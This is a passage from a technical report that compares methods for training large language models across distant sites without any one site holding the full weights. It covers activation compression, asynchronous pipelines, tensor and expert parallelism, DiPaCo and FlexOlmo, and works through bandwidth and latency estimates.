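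This is good evidence about speed and weak evidence about quality. Twelve hours at that rate is about 26 million tokens, while a model of this size would normally train on tens of billions. A second test used a smaller model, with 640 million weights, and trained it on 12 billion tokens, close to the usual recommendation of 20 per weight:

| 640-million-weight model | Perplexity on C4 (web pages) | Perplexity on BookCorpus | Tokens per second |
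|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace network, slow links | 12.53 | 12.67 | 22,000 |
| Ordinary model, fast links | 12.61 | 12.79 | 22,500 |
| Ordinary model, slow links | not trained | not trained | 871 |

Here the compressed model was slightly better after the same number of steps. Ramasinghe and colleagues suggest that the restriction may discourage overfitting. They also compared models with 8 and 16 layers (2 billion and 3.5 billion weights) and found no sign that the compressed version fell behind with depth, which would happen if errors were building up.

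They then trained an 8-billion-weight model across four regions, and the later Pluralis-8B run used the factored form at a similar size. However, Pluralis-8B does not show how much compression harms training, because Avraham and colleagues applied the same compression to their data-centre reference run. The 640-million-weight test is still the best evidence from Pluralis for a full-length comparison with an ordinary model.

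### ResBM

Researchers at Macrocosmos AI, another company working on training over the internet, have proposed a simpler alternative. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) places a small encoder network at the end of one stage and a decoder at the start of the next. The encoder reduces each token's activations from 4,096 numbers to 40 or 32, and the decoder expands them again. Both train along with the rest of the model, so there are no shared directions to maintain.

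Earlier models with such bottlenecks trained badly. Aboudib and colleagues attribute this to breaking the path by which each layer adds to the previous activations, since gradients flow back along that path. Their design keeps a narrow version of it. The first 32 or 40 numbers bypass the encoder and are added to its output. On the other side of the bottleneck, they bypass the decoder in the same way, with zeros filling the remaining places.

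They tested a 2-billion-weight model with a bottleneck after each of its first seven layers, and trained it on 26 billion tokens:

| Model | Optimizer | Numbers sent per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | AdamW | 4,096 | 21.75 |
| ResBM, 100-fold compression | Muon | 40 | 21.60 |
| ResBM, 128-fold compression | Muon | 32 | 21.77 |

This test is much longer than any Pluralis reported at 2 billion weights, but the comparison is uneven because only ResBM used Muon. Muon is a newer optimizer that spreads each update over more directions, and Aboudib and colleagues found that it trains ordinary models faster than AdamW does. Some of ResBM's apparent parity may therefore come from Muon. In a shorter 12-hour test where both models used AdamW, the ordinary model on fast links reached a loss of 3.86, while ResBM on 80-megabit links reached 4.10 with 100-fold compression and 4.05 with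 128-fold. ResBM tends to start slowly and catch up, so the gap might have closed with more training.

Aboudib and colleagues also report that ResBM beat subspace networks whenever both used the same optimizer. They found no official code for subspace networks, so they wrote their own version, and a rival's implementation may understate how well a method performs.

Their finding about Muon matters more for the subspace approach, because ordinary models trained with Muon use more directions than those trained with AdamW, which leaves less for any compression method to remove. The natural loss of rank that Ramasinghe and colleagues rely on comes partly from AdamW, so a developer who prefers Muon might have to send more numbers per token or accept a worse model.

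### Updating the stages without waiting

Compression reduces the data sent between sites, but the sites still wait for each other at every update. They could eliminate this idle time, called the bubble, if each stage updated its weights as soon as it had a gradient and moved straight to the next microbatch.

The trouble is that the gradients are then out of date. A site runs a microbatch forward with one set of weights, and by the time the gradient returns it has updated those weights several times for other microbatches. The delay is longest at the first stage, whose gradients have the furthest to travel. If stage j has a delay of δ updates, its next step is

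w(t + 1) = w(t) − η × (gradient computed at w(t − δ))

where η is the step size. Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ASYNCMESH*, correct for this with Nesterov momentum, an old technique that looks ahead by continuing the last update a little further in the same direction. If the weights are moving steadily, the look-ahead roughly cancels the delay. The correction becomes less accurate as the number of stages grows, though a run with four sites would have few.

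Another obstacle is gradient clipping, a safeguard that shrinks unusually large updates. It normally depends on the size of the gradient over the whole model, so no stage can proceed until all stages have sent their gradient sizes. Agora clips each stage separately. If the limit for the whole model is 1 and there are S stages, each stage's limit is 1/√S, which is 0.5 for four stages. Avraham and colleagues double the limit for the last stage because its gradients are consistently larger.

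### Keeping copies of a stage in agreement

When several machines hold copies of one stage, each trains on different microbatches, so the copies drift apart. SWARM averaged the copies' gradients before every update. Agora instead uses a form of SPARTA (sparse parameter averaging), in which the copies average only a small share of their weights at a time, typically 5%. Agora averages a different 5% every 20 steps, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

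This works because weights change slowly, so an average that is a few steps old is still useful, whereas a gradient is specific to one step. The copies can therefore exchange weights in the background while they keep training.

A copy that overwrites its weights with an old average loses whatever it learned during the exchange. Suppose one weight is 1.00 in copy A and 1.20 in copy B when the exchange starts, so the average is 1.10. By the time the average arrives, training has lowered A's weight to 0.95. Replacing 0.95 with 1.10 would erase that progress. Agora instead adds 0.10, the difference between the average and A's old value, to A's current value, which gives 1.05. Ajanthan and colleagues smooth this correction by keeping a running average of how far each weight moves during an exchange and adding that to the old average.

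They tested this with a 163-million-weight model divided into four stages, with two copies of each. The exchange covered 5% of the weights and arrived ten steps late. These are the perplexities after 30,000 steps on four collections of text:

| Method | WikiText | BookCorpus | OpenWebText | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything synchronised | 21.23 | 35.99 | 35.71 | 36.77 |
| Late averages, no correction | 24.80 | 37.83 | 41.41 | 43.20 |
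| Late averages, corrected | 21.14 | 35.09 | 36.13 | 37.31 |

The correction recovered nearly all the lost quality. In a longer run on FineWeb, the synchronised model scored 19.92 and the asynchronous one 20.10 (lower is better). With 1 billion weights, the asynchronous model was slightly better, scoring 19.53 against 19.62. Although DiLoCo works well with full copies of the model, it did worse than most of the other methods when Ajanthan and colleagues combined it with asynchronous pipelines.

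The method tolerated delays of up to 50 steps and worked even when the copies exchanged only 1% of their weights, but training failed to converge with a delay of 100 steps. Surprisingly, it also failed when the copies exchanged 40% or more. Ajanthan and colleagues think small exchanges are safer because errors in them affect only a small part of the model. All of these tests ran in data centres with artificial delays, and none used a model with more than 1 billion weights.

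Agora allows copies to differ, so it has to send each microbatch back through the same machines that ran its forward pass, because a gradient is correct only for the weights that produced the activations. SWARM's copies were identical, so any of them could handle the backward pass.

A multinational run might not need sparse averaging. If each country held one stage, it could keep all the copies of that stage in its own data centre and synchronise them over fast local links. Averaging between sites is necessary only when two or more sites hold the same stage.

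### What the compression fixes in advance

Both forms of compression require decisions before training starts. For a subspace network, the organisers must choose k, the initial directions in U and the fixed part of the embedding table, and give U and the table to every site. The restriction applies to every layer, even those far from a site boundary, because the activations at a boundary contain what all the earlier layers have added. Because every layer is restricted, the organisers can divide the model between any two layers. ResBM needs bottlenecks only where the model crosses between sites, so a four-site run could use only three, but its designers must know those locations in advance.

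Existing models do not have this structure, so partners could not continue training a published model this way. They would have to train a new one, or at least adapt the old one, which would lower its quality or take extra compute. The restriction also reduces the number of trainable weights. Pluralis-8B has about 8.6 billion, whereas an ordinary model of the same width and depth would have about 12 billion.

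Nobody yet knows how large k must be for much bigger models. Avraham and colleagues used 40 for a 1-billion-weight model of width 2,048 and about 51 for Pluralis-8B, of width 5,120. If this trend continued, traffic would grow much more slowly than the model, but they decline to infer a rule from two cases.

The finished model keeps its compressed form, which is useful if the partners want to run it without gathering the weights in one place. Generating text needs less computation than training, so slow links limit its speed even more. In tests by Ramasinghe and colleagues on a 2-billion-weight model, compression made inference nearly 100 times faster over 80-megabit links.

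## Splitting within layers or by expert

A pipeline gives each site several complete layers. Tensor parallelism and expert parallelism split the layers themselves. This also keeps any site from holding all the weights, but the sites must exchange data several times within each layer. Other methods need far less communication because sites train their parts mostly alone, but each part then tends to work as a model by itself.

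### Dividing one layer between two sites

The usual form of tensor parallelism comes from Nvidia's *Megatron-LM* paper (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019). In each transformer layer, one block processes every token separately. It multiplies the token's activations by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a matrix B.

Suppose a model has a width of 2, and its nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero. A token arrives with activations x = (1, 2). The rows of A are (1, 4) and (1, −1), and the rows of B are (2, 1) and (−1, 3). Each site stores one column of A and one row of B:

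| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column of A | (1, 1) | (4, −1) |
| x times the column | 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 2 |
| After the nonlinear function | 3 | 2 |
| Row of B | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Partial result | (6, 3) | (−2, 6) |

The partial results add up to (4, 9), which is what one machine with both matrices would compute. The sites have to add them before the next block, which rescales the activations and applies more nonlinear functions, because these operations give wrong answers when applied to the parts of a sum separately.

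Splitting A by rows instead of columns would cause this problem earlier. The sites would compute (1, 4) and (2, −2), which add up to the correct (3, 2). But if each site applied the nonlinear function before adding, they would get (1, 4) and (2, 0), which add up to (3, 4). Shoeybi and colleagues split A into columns and B into rows, so the whole block needs only one all-reduce.

Each layer also has an attention block, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. The block consists of parallel units called heads, so each site can compute some of them, and the sites sum their partial results at the end. A layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A 32-layer model needs 128 for every microbatch, one after another, whereas a microbatch in a four-site pipeline crosses between sites only six times. If the sites were 6,000 kilometres apart, the 128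 exchanges would add almost four seconds of waiting.

Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model with 8.3 billion weights on 512 data-centre processors, using tensor parallelism to divide each copy among eight, and reached 76% of the ideal speed. Avraham and colleagues left tensor parallelism out of Agora, which is intended for training over the internet.

Tensor parallelism would otherwise suit weight denial well. Shoeybi and colleagues split the embedding table too, and copied only the weights that rescale activations to every machine. There are about half a million of these in the 8-billion-weight example. A site could run its slice alone as a thinner model, but the slice was never trained to work without the other slices' partial results. It might still be a useful starting point for retraining. With two sites, each also receives the other's partial results and has the inputs that produced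 them, which would help it train a replacement for the missing half.

### How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens

A mixture-of-experts layer has ordinary attention but replaces the block after it with many smaller ones, the experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose design appears in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), gives expert i a score between 0 and 1:

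sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

Here u is the token's activations, eᵢ is a learned vector for the expert, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores and weights each expert's output by its score divided by the sum of the chosen experts' scores.

Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and each token uses two. The router picks experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. To balance the load, DeepSeek-V3 adds a correction to each score when choosing experts, and lowers the correction for overloaded experts. A correction of −0.2 for expert 3 would send this token to expert 4 instead.

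With the experts at different sites, one layer works as follows:

1. Each site runs attention and the router on its own text.
2. It sends each token's activations to the sites that have the chosen experts. Engineers call this the dispatch.
3. Each site runs its experts on the tokens it has received.
4. The outputs return to the site each token came from, which adds them up. This is the combine.

*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes both transfers as all-to-all exchanges, in which any machine may have data for any other. The amount of data varies with the router's choices. The backward pass repeats the two exchanges with gradients, so each mixture-of-experts layer needs four, the same number as a layer under tensor parallelism.

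### DeepSeek-V3's limit on traffic

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 processors, in servers of eight. Processors exchanged 160 gigabytes per second within a server and 50 between servers. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router sent each token to eight of 256 experts, and a shared expert processed every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the 256 experts formed eight groups of 32, with one group on each server.

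If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, its activations would cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to at most four servers. The router rates each server by the sum of its two highest expert scores, keeps the best four servers, and chooses the eight experts from those. The activations travel once to each server, where faster internal links carry them to the right processors. With the same traffic between servers, a token could have used up to 13 experts. DeepSeek also sent the activations to the experts as 8-bit numbers.

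Even so, communication took about as long as computation. A schedule called DualPipe hid nearly all of this delay by exchanging data for one microbatch while computing another. This works only if the exchange takes no longer than the computation. A run split across distant sites could use the same routing rule to limit how many sites a token may reach, but it would need very fast links to hide the remaining communication delay.

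*HybridEP* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that expert parallelism between data centres could take up more than 90% of training time at low bandwidth. The system reduces this traffic by copying some experts to the sites that need them. Activations have to travel to an expert and back, while a copied expert travels once, can be sent early and compresses well. Copying therefore helps when the expert is small compared with the activations it would receive. The system was up to 5.6 times as fast as existing ones on constrained links, and up to 1.45 times as fast as ordinary expert parallelism in simulations of 1,000 data centres. But it gains this speed by giving sites each other's weights, which is what weight denial is meant to prevent.

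### The parts that every site has

Expert parallelism divides only the experts. As *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes, the other layers work as they would in ordinary parallel training. Unless the organisers also split those layers, every site has all the attention layers, the embedding table, the router and any shared experts.

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.3 billion weights. Each of four sites trained the common parts and a quarter of the experts, about 2.5 billion weights in all. This implies that the experts contain about 6.4 billion weights and the common parts 0.9 billion. With expert parallelism, each site would therefore need about a third of the model.

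That third would be more useful than a third of the layers, because it contains a complete route from text to prediction. A site could change the router to choose only its own experts. The resulting model's performance would depend on how much the experts had specialised, but these models can tolerate some missing experts.

Organisers could avoid giving every site the common parts by using a pipeline between sites and expert parallelism only within each site. DeepSeek combined the two methods inside its data centre, with 16 pipeline stages, so no processor had all the attention layers. Used across sites, this combination would also keep the all-to-all exchanges on fast local links.

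### Experts on volunteers' computers

*Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed Learning@home, a system for training on home computers. Each volunteer's machine holds a few experts and a router, and receives activations over the internet for every batch.

To avoid waiting for slow connections, the system processes many batches at once, and each expert updates its weights as soon as a gradient arrives. Two batches often use different experts, so these updates interfere less than they would in an ordinary model. If an expert fails to respond, the layer averages the outputs of the others.

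In speed tests, adding delays of almost 200 milliseconds barely reduced throughput, and three cloud machines in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe gave similar results. Ryabinin and Gusev also trained a small language model with 256 experts across 16 layers, using four experts per layer at a time. Its dimensions imply that the experts held roughly 90 million weights. The model still learned with an average delay of one second and 10% of requests failing. The failures improved the results, perhaps by reducing overfitting to the small dataset.

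Each expert in this model was a small transformer layer with its own attention, so volunteers held fewer weights in common than they would in DeepSeek's design. A volunteer with experts in only a few of the 16 layers could not run the model alone. However, the tests were tiny by current standards, and activations still had to cross the internet at every layer.

### Training complete paths separately

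A site can avoid exchanging activations only if it can compute a loss from text by itself. In that case, the part it holds already works as a model, however small.

*DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) deliberately splits a transformer this way. It divides the model into two levels, each a block of consecutive layers, and trains 16 alternative versions of each block. Any lower block can connect to any upper block, which makes 256 possible paths. Each path has 150 million weights, and a worker needs only one path at a time.

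The router assigns each document to a path based on its first 32 tokens. It does this before training, so each worker can receive its text in advance. Workers train for about 150 steps, then average each block with the copies from other paths that use it, applying the same momentum update as DiLoCo.

These are the perplexities on web text:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 150 million weights | 16.23 |
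| DiPaCo, 256 paths, one path per document | 12.39 |
| DiPaCo, 256 paths, with early stopping and a new path every 64 tokens | 11.38 |
| Ordinary model, 1.3 billion weights | 11.41 |

DiPaCo matched the larger model in 45% less time, but only by training many paths at once. By a rough count, it used 20 times as much computation. The researchers acknowledge that it is much less efficient than a well-sized ordinary model, and they tested only one path size and one dataset. The comparison is still relevant to weight denial because it shows that the full set of paths can be worth far more than a typical model the size of one path.

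FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), needs no communication during expert training. It is designed for organisations that want to contribute private data without sharing it. Everyone starts with the same public model of 7 billion weights. Each data owner adds one expert, freezes the rest, and trains the expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The organisers then combine the experts into a model with 37 billion weights.

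The experts work together because each was trained to work with the same frozen public model. In a smaller test with four datasets, the combined model averaged 46.7 on standard benchmarks when the experts were trained this way and 38.8 when they were not. Training the router further raised the score to 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much, so training separately did little harm to performance at this scale.

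But the shared public model is also what makes each owner's part useful alone. Shi and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-weight models on each dataset, which gives some idea of what an owner could do without the others:

| Test | Public model | Mathematics data only | Code data only | Combined FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 31 tasks | 42.4 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 6.0 | 48.5 |
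| Code | 1.1 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 60.4 |

Specialised models beat the combined one in their own subjects, though they were worse overall. The part an owner actually holds would probably keep more general ability, because it includes the unchanged public expert. Shi and colleagues also found that removing the news expert from the combined model reduced its news-writing score but had little effect on unrelated tasks, so a partner that lacked one expert might lose very little.

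### Smaller networks inside one model

*Model Parallelism With Subnetwork Data Parallelism* (Singh, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models without experts. Each worker gets a fixed selection of the model's layers or attention heads. In the version called forward masking, each worker processes text without the parts it lacks. Workers average the weights they have in common after every step, without exchanging activations.

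With 69% of the components on each worker, a 1-billion-weight model needed 28% less memory than with ordinary data parallelism and reached an equal or lower loss. A 500-million-weight model did as well with half the components on each worker. Both tests ran for more steps to equalise total computation. Each worker lacks some weights but holds a large working part of the model, and two workers together might hold all the components.

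*Distributed Learning of Deep Neural Networks using Independent Subnet Training* (2019) describes a method that gives each site much less of the model by randomly dividing the neurons in each layer among n sites. Each site needs only the weights that connect its own neurons, about 1/n² of each matrix. With four sites, each holds a sixteenth of the matrix and together they hold a quarter, so the other three quarters must be stored somewhere while the sites train. Singh and colleagues note that this research focused on simple networks, not transformers.

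### Savings that leave a full copy

Some methods train only part of the model at each site but still require the site to hold all of it. In backward masking, Singh and colleagues' other version, each worker uses every weight in the forward pass but saves memory by computing gradients for only some.

Zhang and colleagues take a similar approach in SPES, which they used for models of 2, 7 and 9 billion weights. Each site trains the common parts and its own experts, and freezes the other experts. The router can still send tokens to the frozen experts, so each site needs copies of them. After each round, every site receives the updated weights of the whole model.

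SPES nonetheless trains efficiently. With a 1-billion-weight model and 50 billion tokens, it averaged 51.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.0 for ordinary training and 49.8 for DiLoCo. For the 7-billion-weight model, each site uploaded 9.8 GB per round instead of 28.6 GB. In a speed test with an exchange every 50 steps, SPES ran at 97% of the speed of a conventional cluster. However, the sites had network connections of 13 to 17 gigabits per second, much faster than a home connection.

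### What each site ends up with

The table uses the three grades of weight denial from earlier. Grade 2 means that no single site has the complete weights at any moment.

| Method | What one site has | Exchanges between sites | Grade | What the site can run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Four per layer | 2 | A thinner model, not trained to work alone |
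| Expert parallelism | Common parts and its own experts | Four per mixture-of-experts layer | 2 | A model with fewer experts |
| Learning@home | Its own experts and a router | Every batch, at every layer | 2 | Usually nothing complete |
| DiPaCo | One path at a time | About every 150 steps | 2, if paths stay at fixed sites | A 150-million-weight model |
| FlexOlmo | The public model and its own expert | None until the experts are combined | 2, until then | A specialised model |
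| Forward masking | A fixed part of the network | Every step | 2 | A smaller model |
| Backward masking | Everything | Every step | None | The complete model |
| SPES | Everything | Every 50 steps in the speed test | None | The complete model |

DiPaCo's condition matters because its workers take jobs from a shared queue, so one site may train many paths over time. In the 16 × 16 layout, 16 well-chosen paths together contain every block. Permanently assigning each path to one site would prevent a site from accumulating all the blocks this way, but the system could then no longer give work to whichever machine was free.

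Grade 3, which stops any party from assembling the weights over time, is harder to achieve. Learning@home regularly saves every expert to a shared store that all participants can read, so that a new volunteer can replace one who leaves. DiPaCo saves its paths to Google's own file system. Google could therefore assemble the whole model, although Douillard and colleagues write that it is "never materialized in a single location". FlexOlmo's developers published the combined model. None of these systems was designed to keep the weights from its organisers. That would require each site to keep its own checkpoints, and losing a site could then mean losing its part of the model.

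## The bandwidth and latency each scheme needs

A pipeline communicates far more often than DiLoCo, so weight denial over home connections needs much faster links than training with full copies, unless the activations can be compressed heavily. For a handful of large sites, a compressed pipeline and DiLoCo need similar bandwidth, and good fibre links can carry the activations without any compression.

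### How much data each method sends

The traffic depends on these quantities:

- P is the number of weights in the model, L the number of layers and d the width.
- B is the number of tokens per step, where a step is one update of the weights, and t is the time a step takes in seconds.
- b is the number of bits per value sent.
- M is the number of sites.
- H is the number of steps between DiLoCo exchanges.
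- c is the factor by which compression shrinks the activations.

An all-reduce delivers about two numbers to each site for every number it averages. With four sites, each site averages a quarter of the weights. It receives the other three sites' values for that quarter, averages them with its own, and later receives the other three averaged quarters. Each site therefore receives 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 numbers per weight, and this figure approaches 2 as more sites join.

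In a pipeline, each token's activations cross a boundary once and its gradients cross back once, so each direction carries Bd numbers per step. Tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces per layer, each over Bd numbers. Expert parallelism also needs four exchanges per layer, but each site sends only its own share of the tokens, B/M.

| Method | Bits each site receives per second |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2Pb / t |
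| DiLoCo | 2Pb / (Ht) |
| Pipeline, at each boundary and in each direction | Bdb / (ct) |
| Tensor parallelism | 8LBdb / t |
| Expert parallelism | 4LBdb / (Mt) |

For every method except the pipeline, the exact figure is (M − 1)/M of the one shown, or three quarters of it with four sites. The last row assumes that every layer has experts, each token uses one expert per layer, and the router spreads tokens evenly over the sites. Tokens that use experts at several sites need more bandwidth.

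In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) derive similar formulas for training inside a data centre. Their count for tensor parallelism leaves out the attention block, so a full transformer layer needs twice that amount. Their count for expert parallelism is half the one above, because they let a token travel from one expert to the next without returning to the site it came from.

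Doubling the batch size B roughly doubles t, which halves the traffic for data parallelism and DiLoCo. The pipeline's traffic stays the same because it depends on B/t, the number of tokens the run processes per second. Developers cannot keep enlarging the batch, though, because beyond the critical batch size, extra text barely improves each update. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites work suggesting that this limit grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text.

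The formulas give averages and assume that sites keep computing while the data travels. The original DiLoCo sends everything at once and waits, so it needs a link much faster than its average traffic rate.

### Over a home connection

Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 Mbit/s. Ordinary data parallelism is hopeless at that speed. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights and 32 bits per value, one exchange would take

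2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 720,000 seconds

or about eight days. The run would need some 235,000 of them, which comes to more than 5,000 years.

A pipeline sends much less at a time. In Pluralis-8B, the width is 5,120 and a microbatch contains one sequence of 4,096 tokens. Avraham and colleagues calculate that at 32 bits per value, the activations at one boundary come to

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 = 671 million bits

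Sending the uncompressed activations, about 670 Mbit, takes 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbit/s, the minimum speed required of contributors. A typical contributor's machine needed only about 0.3 seconds to compute one pass through its layers, so it would have spent most of its time waiting. Compressing the activations a hundredfold leaves 6.7 Mbit, which takes 34 milliseconds to send, much less than the computing time.

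Contributors also had to keep their copies of a stage in agreement, which took more bandwidth than the pipeline did. Avraham and colleagues allowed for three sets of activations and three sets of gradients per second, plus a ten-second exchange to average the weights. The total was 113 Mbit/s with 16-bit averaged weights and 186 Mbit/s with 32-bit ones. The extra 16 bits per weight added 73 Mbit/s, so activations and gradients took only about 40 Mbit/s of either total.

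Avraham and colleagues simulated contributors with different connections to choose the entry requirements. At 200 Mbit/s, fewer than 15% of averaging exchanges lost any data, with round trips of up to 120 milliseconds. Failures were more common at 50 and 100 Mbit/s. Long round trips also slowed the exchanges, by a factor of more than 2.5 at 120 milliseconds. They chose to require at least 200 Mbit/s and round trips of at most 80 milliseconds.

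That excludes many homes, because a contributor has to send about as much data as it receives. The people who joined had unusually good connections, with a median download speed of 703 Mbit/s and a median latency of 28 milliseconds.

### Between four large sites

A joint project between governments would have fewer sites and far more processors at each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models, gives enough detail about Llama 3 405B to work through such a case. The model has 405 billion weights, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For most of the training, Meta used 16,384 processors, each performing 400 trillion operations per second, and a batch of about 16.8 million tokens.

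Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A step therefore lasts

6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million / (16,384 × 400 trillion) ≈ 6.2 seconds

Suppose that four sites with 4,096 of these processors each shared the run, and that they lost no speed. One pipeline boundary would carry

16.8 million × 16,384 × 16 / 6.2 ≈ 0.7 trillion bits per second

in each direction, or 0.7 Tbit/s. Compression by a factor of 100 would reduce this to 7 Gbit/s. The two middle sites would receive twice as much, because activations reach them from one neighbour and gradients from the other.

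The table applies the other formulas to the same run. Its figures are calculated from Meta's settings, not measured. Llama 3 405B has no experts, so the last row is for a hypothetical model with experts and the same width, depth, batch and step time.

| Method, with 16-bit values unless stated | Received by the busiest site |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 16 Gbit/s |
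| DiLoCo, H = 100, 4-bit values | 4 Gbit/s |
| Pipeline | 1.4 Tbit/s |
| Pipeline, compressed 100-fold | 14 Gbit/s |
| Tensor parallelism | 530 Tbit/s |
| Expert parallelism | 67 Tbit/s |

With many sites instead of four, the 16-bit DiLoCo figure would approach 21 Gbit/s.

DiLoCo and the compressed pipeline need almost the same bandwidth, at 16 and 14 Gbit/s. Ordinary data parallelism and the uncompressed pipeline are also close to each other. These matches are partly a coincidence of the settings, since a longer interval between exchanges or rounding to four bits favours DiLoCo. Still, the pipeline's bandwidth needs are comparable to those of methods that people already use over long distances.

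The compressed figure may be too low. Ramasinghe and colleagues and the Pluralis-8B run used 100-fold compression on models of no more than about 8 billion weights, and a model with 50 times as many might tolerate less compression. If it tolerated only 10-fold compression, each boundary would need 70 Gbit/s.

Kale and colleagues simulated how fast the links between sites must be when each site holds a full copy of the model. The table shows the bandwidth that kept processors computing 95% of the time. "Eager updates" refers to their version of DiLoCo in which an exchange can take a whole round.

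| Model size | Computing time per step | Data parallelism | Eager updates, 4-bit values, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.1 s | 222 Gbit/s | 0.2 Gbit/s |
| 10 billion | 0.8 s | 268 Gbit/s | 0.3 Gbit/s |
| 100 billion | 4.9 s | 391 Gbit/s | 0.3 Gbit/s |

For two sites and the largest model, the formulas give about 330 Gbit/s for data parallelism at 16 bits, reasonably close to the simulated figure. For eager updates they give 0.8 Gbit/s, more than twice the simulated figure. The simulation may be based on a more favourable traffic count, so a planner would do better to assume 1 Gbit/s, which is still very modest for a data centre link.

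An exchange needs much more bandwidth if training has to stop while it runs. In the four-site example, a DiLoCo round of 100 steps lasts about ten minutes. To lose no more than 5% of training time, the sites would have to exchange their 16-bit differences in 31 seconds, which would require over 300 Gbit/s. The later versions of DiLoCo are therefore as useful for spreading out the traffic as for reducing it.

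### Exchanges that have to happen in order

When each exchange must finish before the next can begin, the delay is the number of exchanges multiplied by the one-way latency. Over 8,000 kilometres of fibre, that latency is 40 milliseconds.

For the same four-site run, the minimum waiting time is:

| Method | One-way trips in sequence | Waiting time at 40 ms |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 2 every 100 steps | 0.08 s per 100 steps |
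| Data parallelism | 2 per step | 0.08 s per step |
| Pipeline | 6 per microbatch | 0.24 s |
| Tensor parallelism | 4 × 126 = 504 per microbatch | 20 s |
| Expert parallelism, with experts in every layer | 504 per microbatch | 20 s |

The figure for tensor parallelism is a best case. It assumes that each site sends its partial results directly to all the others, which requires twice the traffic listed in the earlier table. The usual all-reduce saves bandwidth by working in two stages, but it would take 40 seconds.

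A site can compute other microbatches while it waits, so it would not be idle for the full 20 seconds. But no site can finish an update until the last gradient arrives. A step with 6.2 seconds of computation would therefore take at least 20 seconds, and the processors would be busy less than a third of the time. Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations corresponds to about 930,000 steps of this size. The computation alone would take 67 days, but the run would take at least 217 days with tensor parallelism between the sites.

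A larger batch could fill the gap. About 54 million tokens per step would give the processors 20 seconds of work, and Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million. Latency alone might therefore not rule out tensor parallelism between continents, though the sites would need enough memory for all the microbatches in flight. The bandwidth requirement is harder to overcome, because a larger batch does not reduce the 530 Tbit/s needed.

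A pipeline slows down much less. Its 0.24-second delay occurs about once per step, so it lengthens a 6.2-second step by roughly 4%, on top of the pipeline's usual idle time.

Some of the usual ways to reduce that idle time suit distant sites badly. One is interleaving, which Meta used in its own data centre. It gives each machine several separate blocks of layers instead of one, so a microbatch passes through the machines several times. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the idle share, for N machines with i blocks each and m microbatches, as

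(N − 1) / (N − 1 + im)

Interleaving adds little overhead over fast local links. But with four sites and four blocks at each, activations would cross between sites 15 times in a forward pass instead of three, increasing total traffic and delay fivefold.

A newer schedule would work better over long distances. Each stage first computes and sends the gradient that the previous stage needs, then computes the gradient for its own weights when the machine would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that this can eliminate the idle time with as few as 2N − 1 microbatches, or seven for four sites, ignoring latency between them. It needs about twice as much memory as interleaving but adds no traffic.

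### What real links can carry

Companies that train across several data centres lay or lease optical fibre rather than use the public internet. According to Epoch AI, standard equipment sends 800 Gbit/s per channel and 64 channels per fibre pair, a total of about 51 Tbit/s. In the four-site example, uncompressed boundary traffic would fill most of one channel, and 100-fold compression would reduce that to less than 1% of the channel.

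Links between continents are scarcer, but they are also fast enough. The MAREA cable across the Atlantic has a capacity of 200 Tbit/s, and an uncompressed boundary would use about 0.35% of that. Tensor parallelism would need the capacity of more than two and a half such cables for each site.

Volunteers on home connections need compression to train a pipeline, but governments with leased fibre could do without it at this scale. They would then avoid the fixed directions of subspace networks and the uncertainty about how well those networks work in larger models. They could also use milder compression, such as sending 8-bit numbers.

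Much faster networks are possible on land. Epoch AI estimated the cost of one joining 23 hypothetical data centres in the eastern United States, with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and 6,000 Tbit/s between neighbouring sites. The sites could average the gradients of a model with 72 trillion weights in about 0.22 seconds, and could do this at every step instead of using DiLoCo. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. More than half of the $410 million would go on burying the cable, and that expense is the same however much data the cable carries. The estimate leaves out getting permits in many places, which Epoch expects to be complicated.

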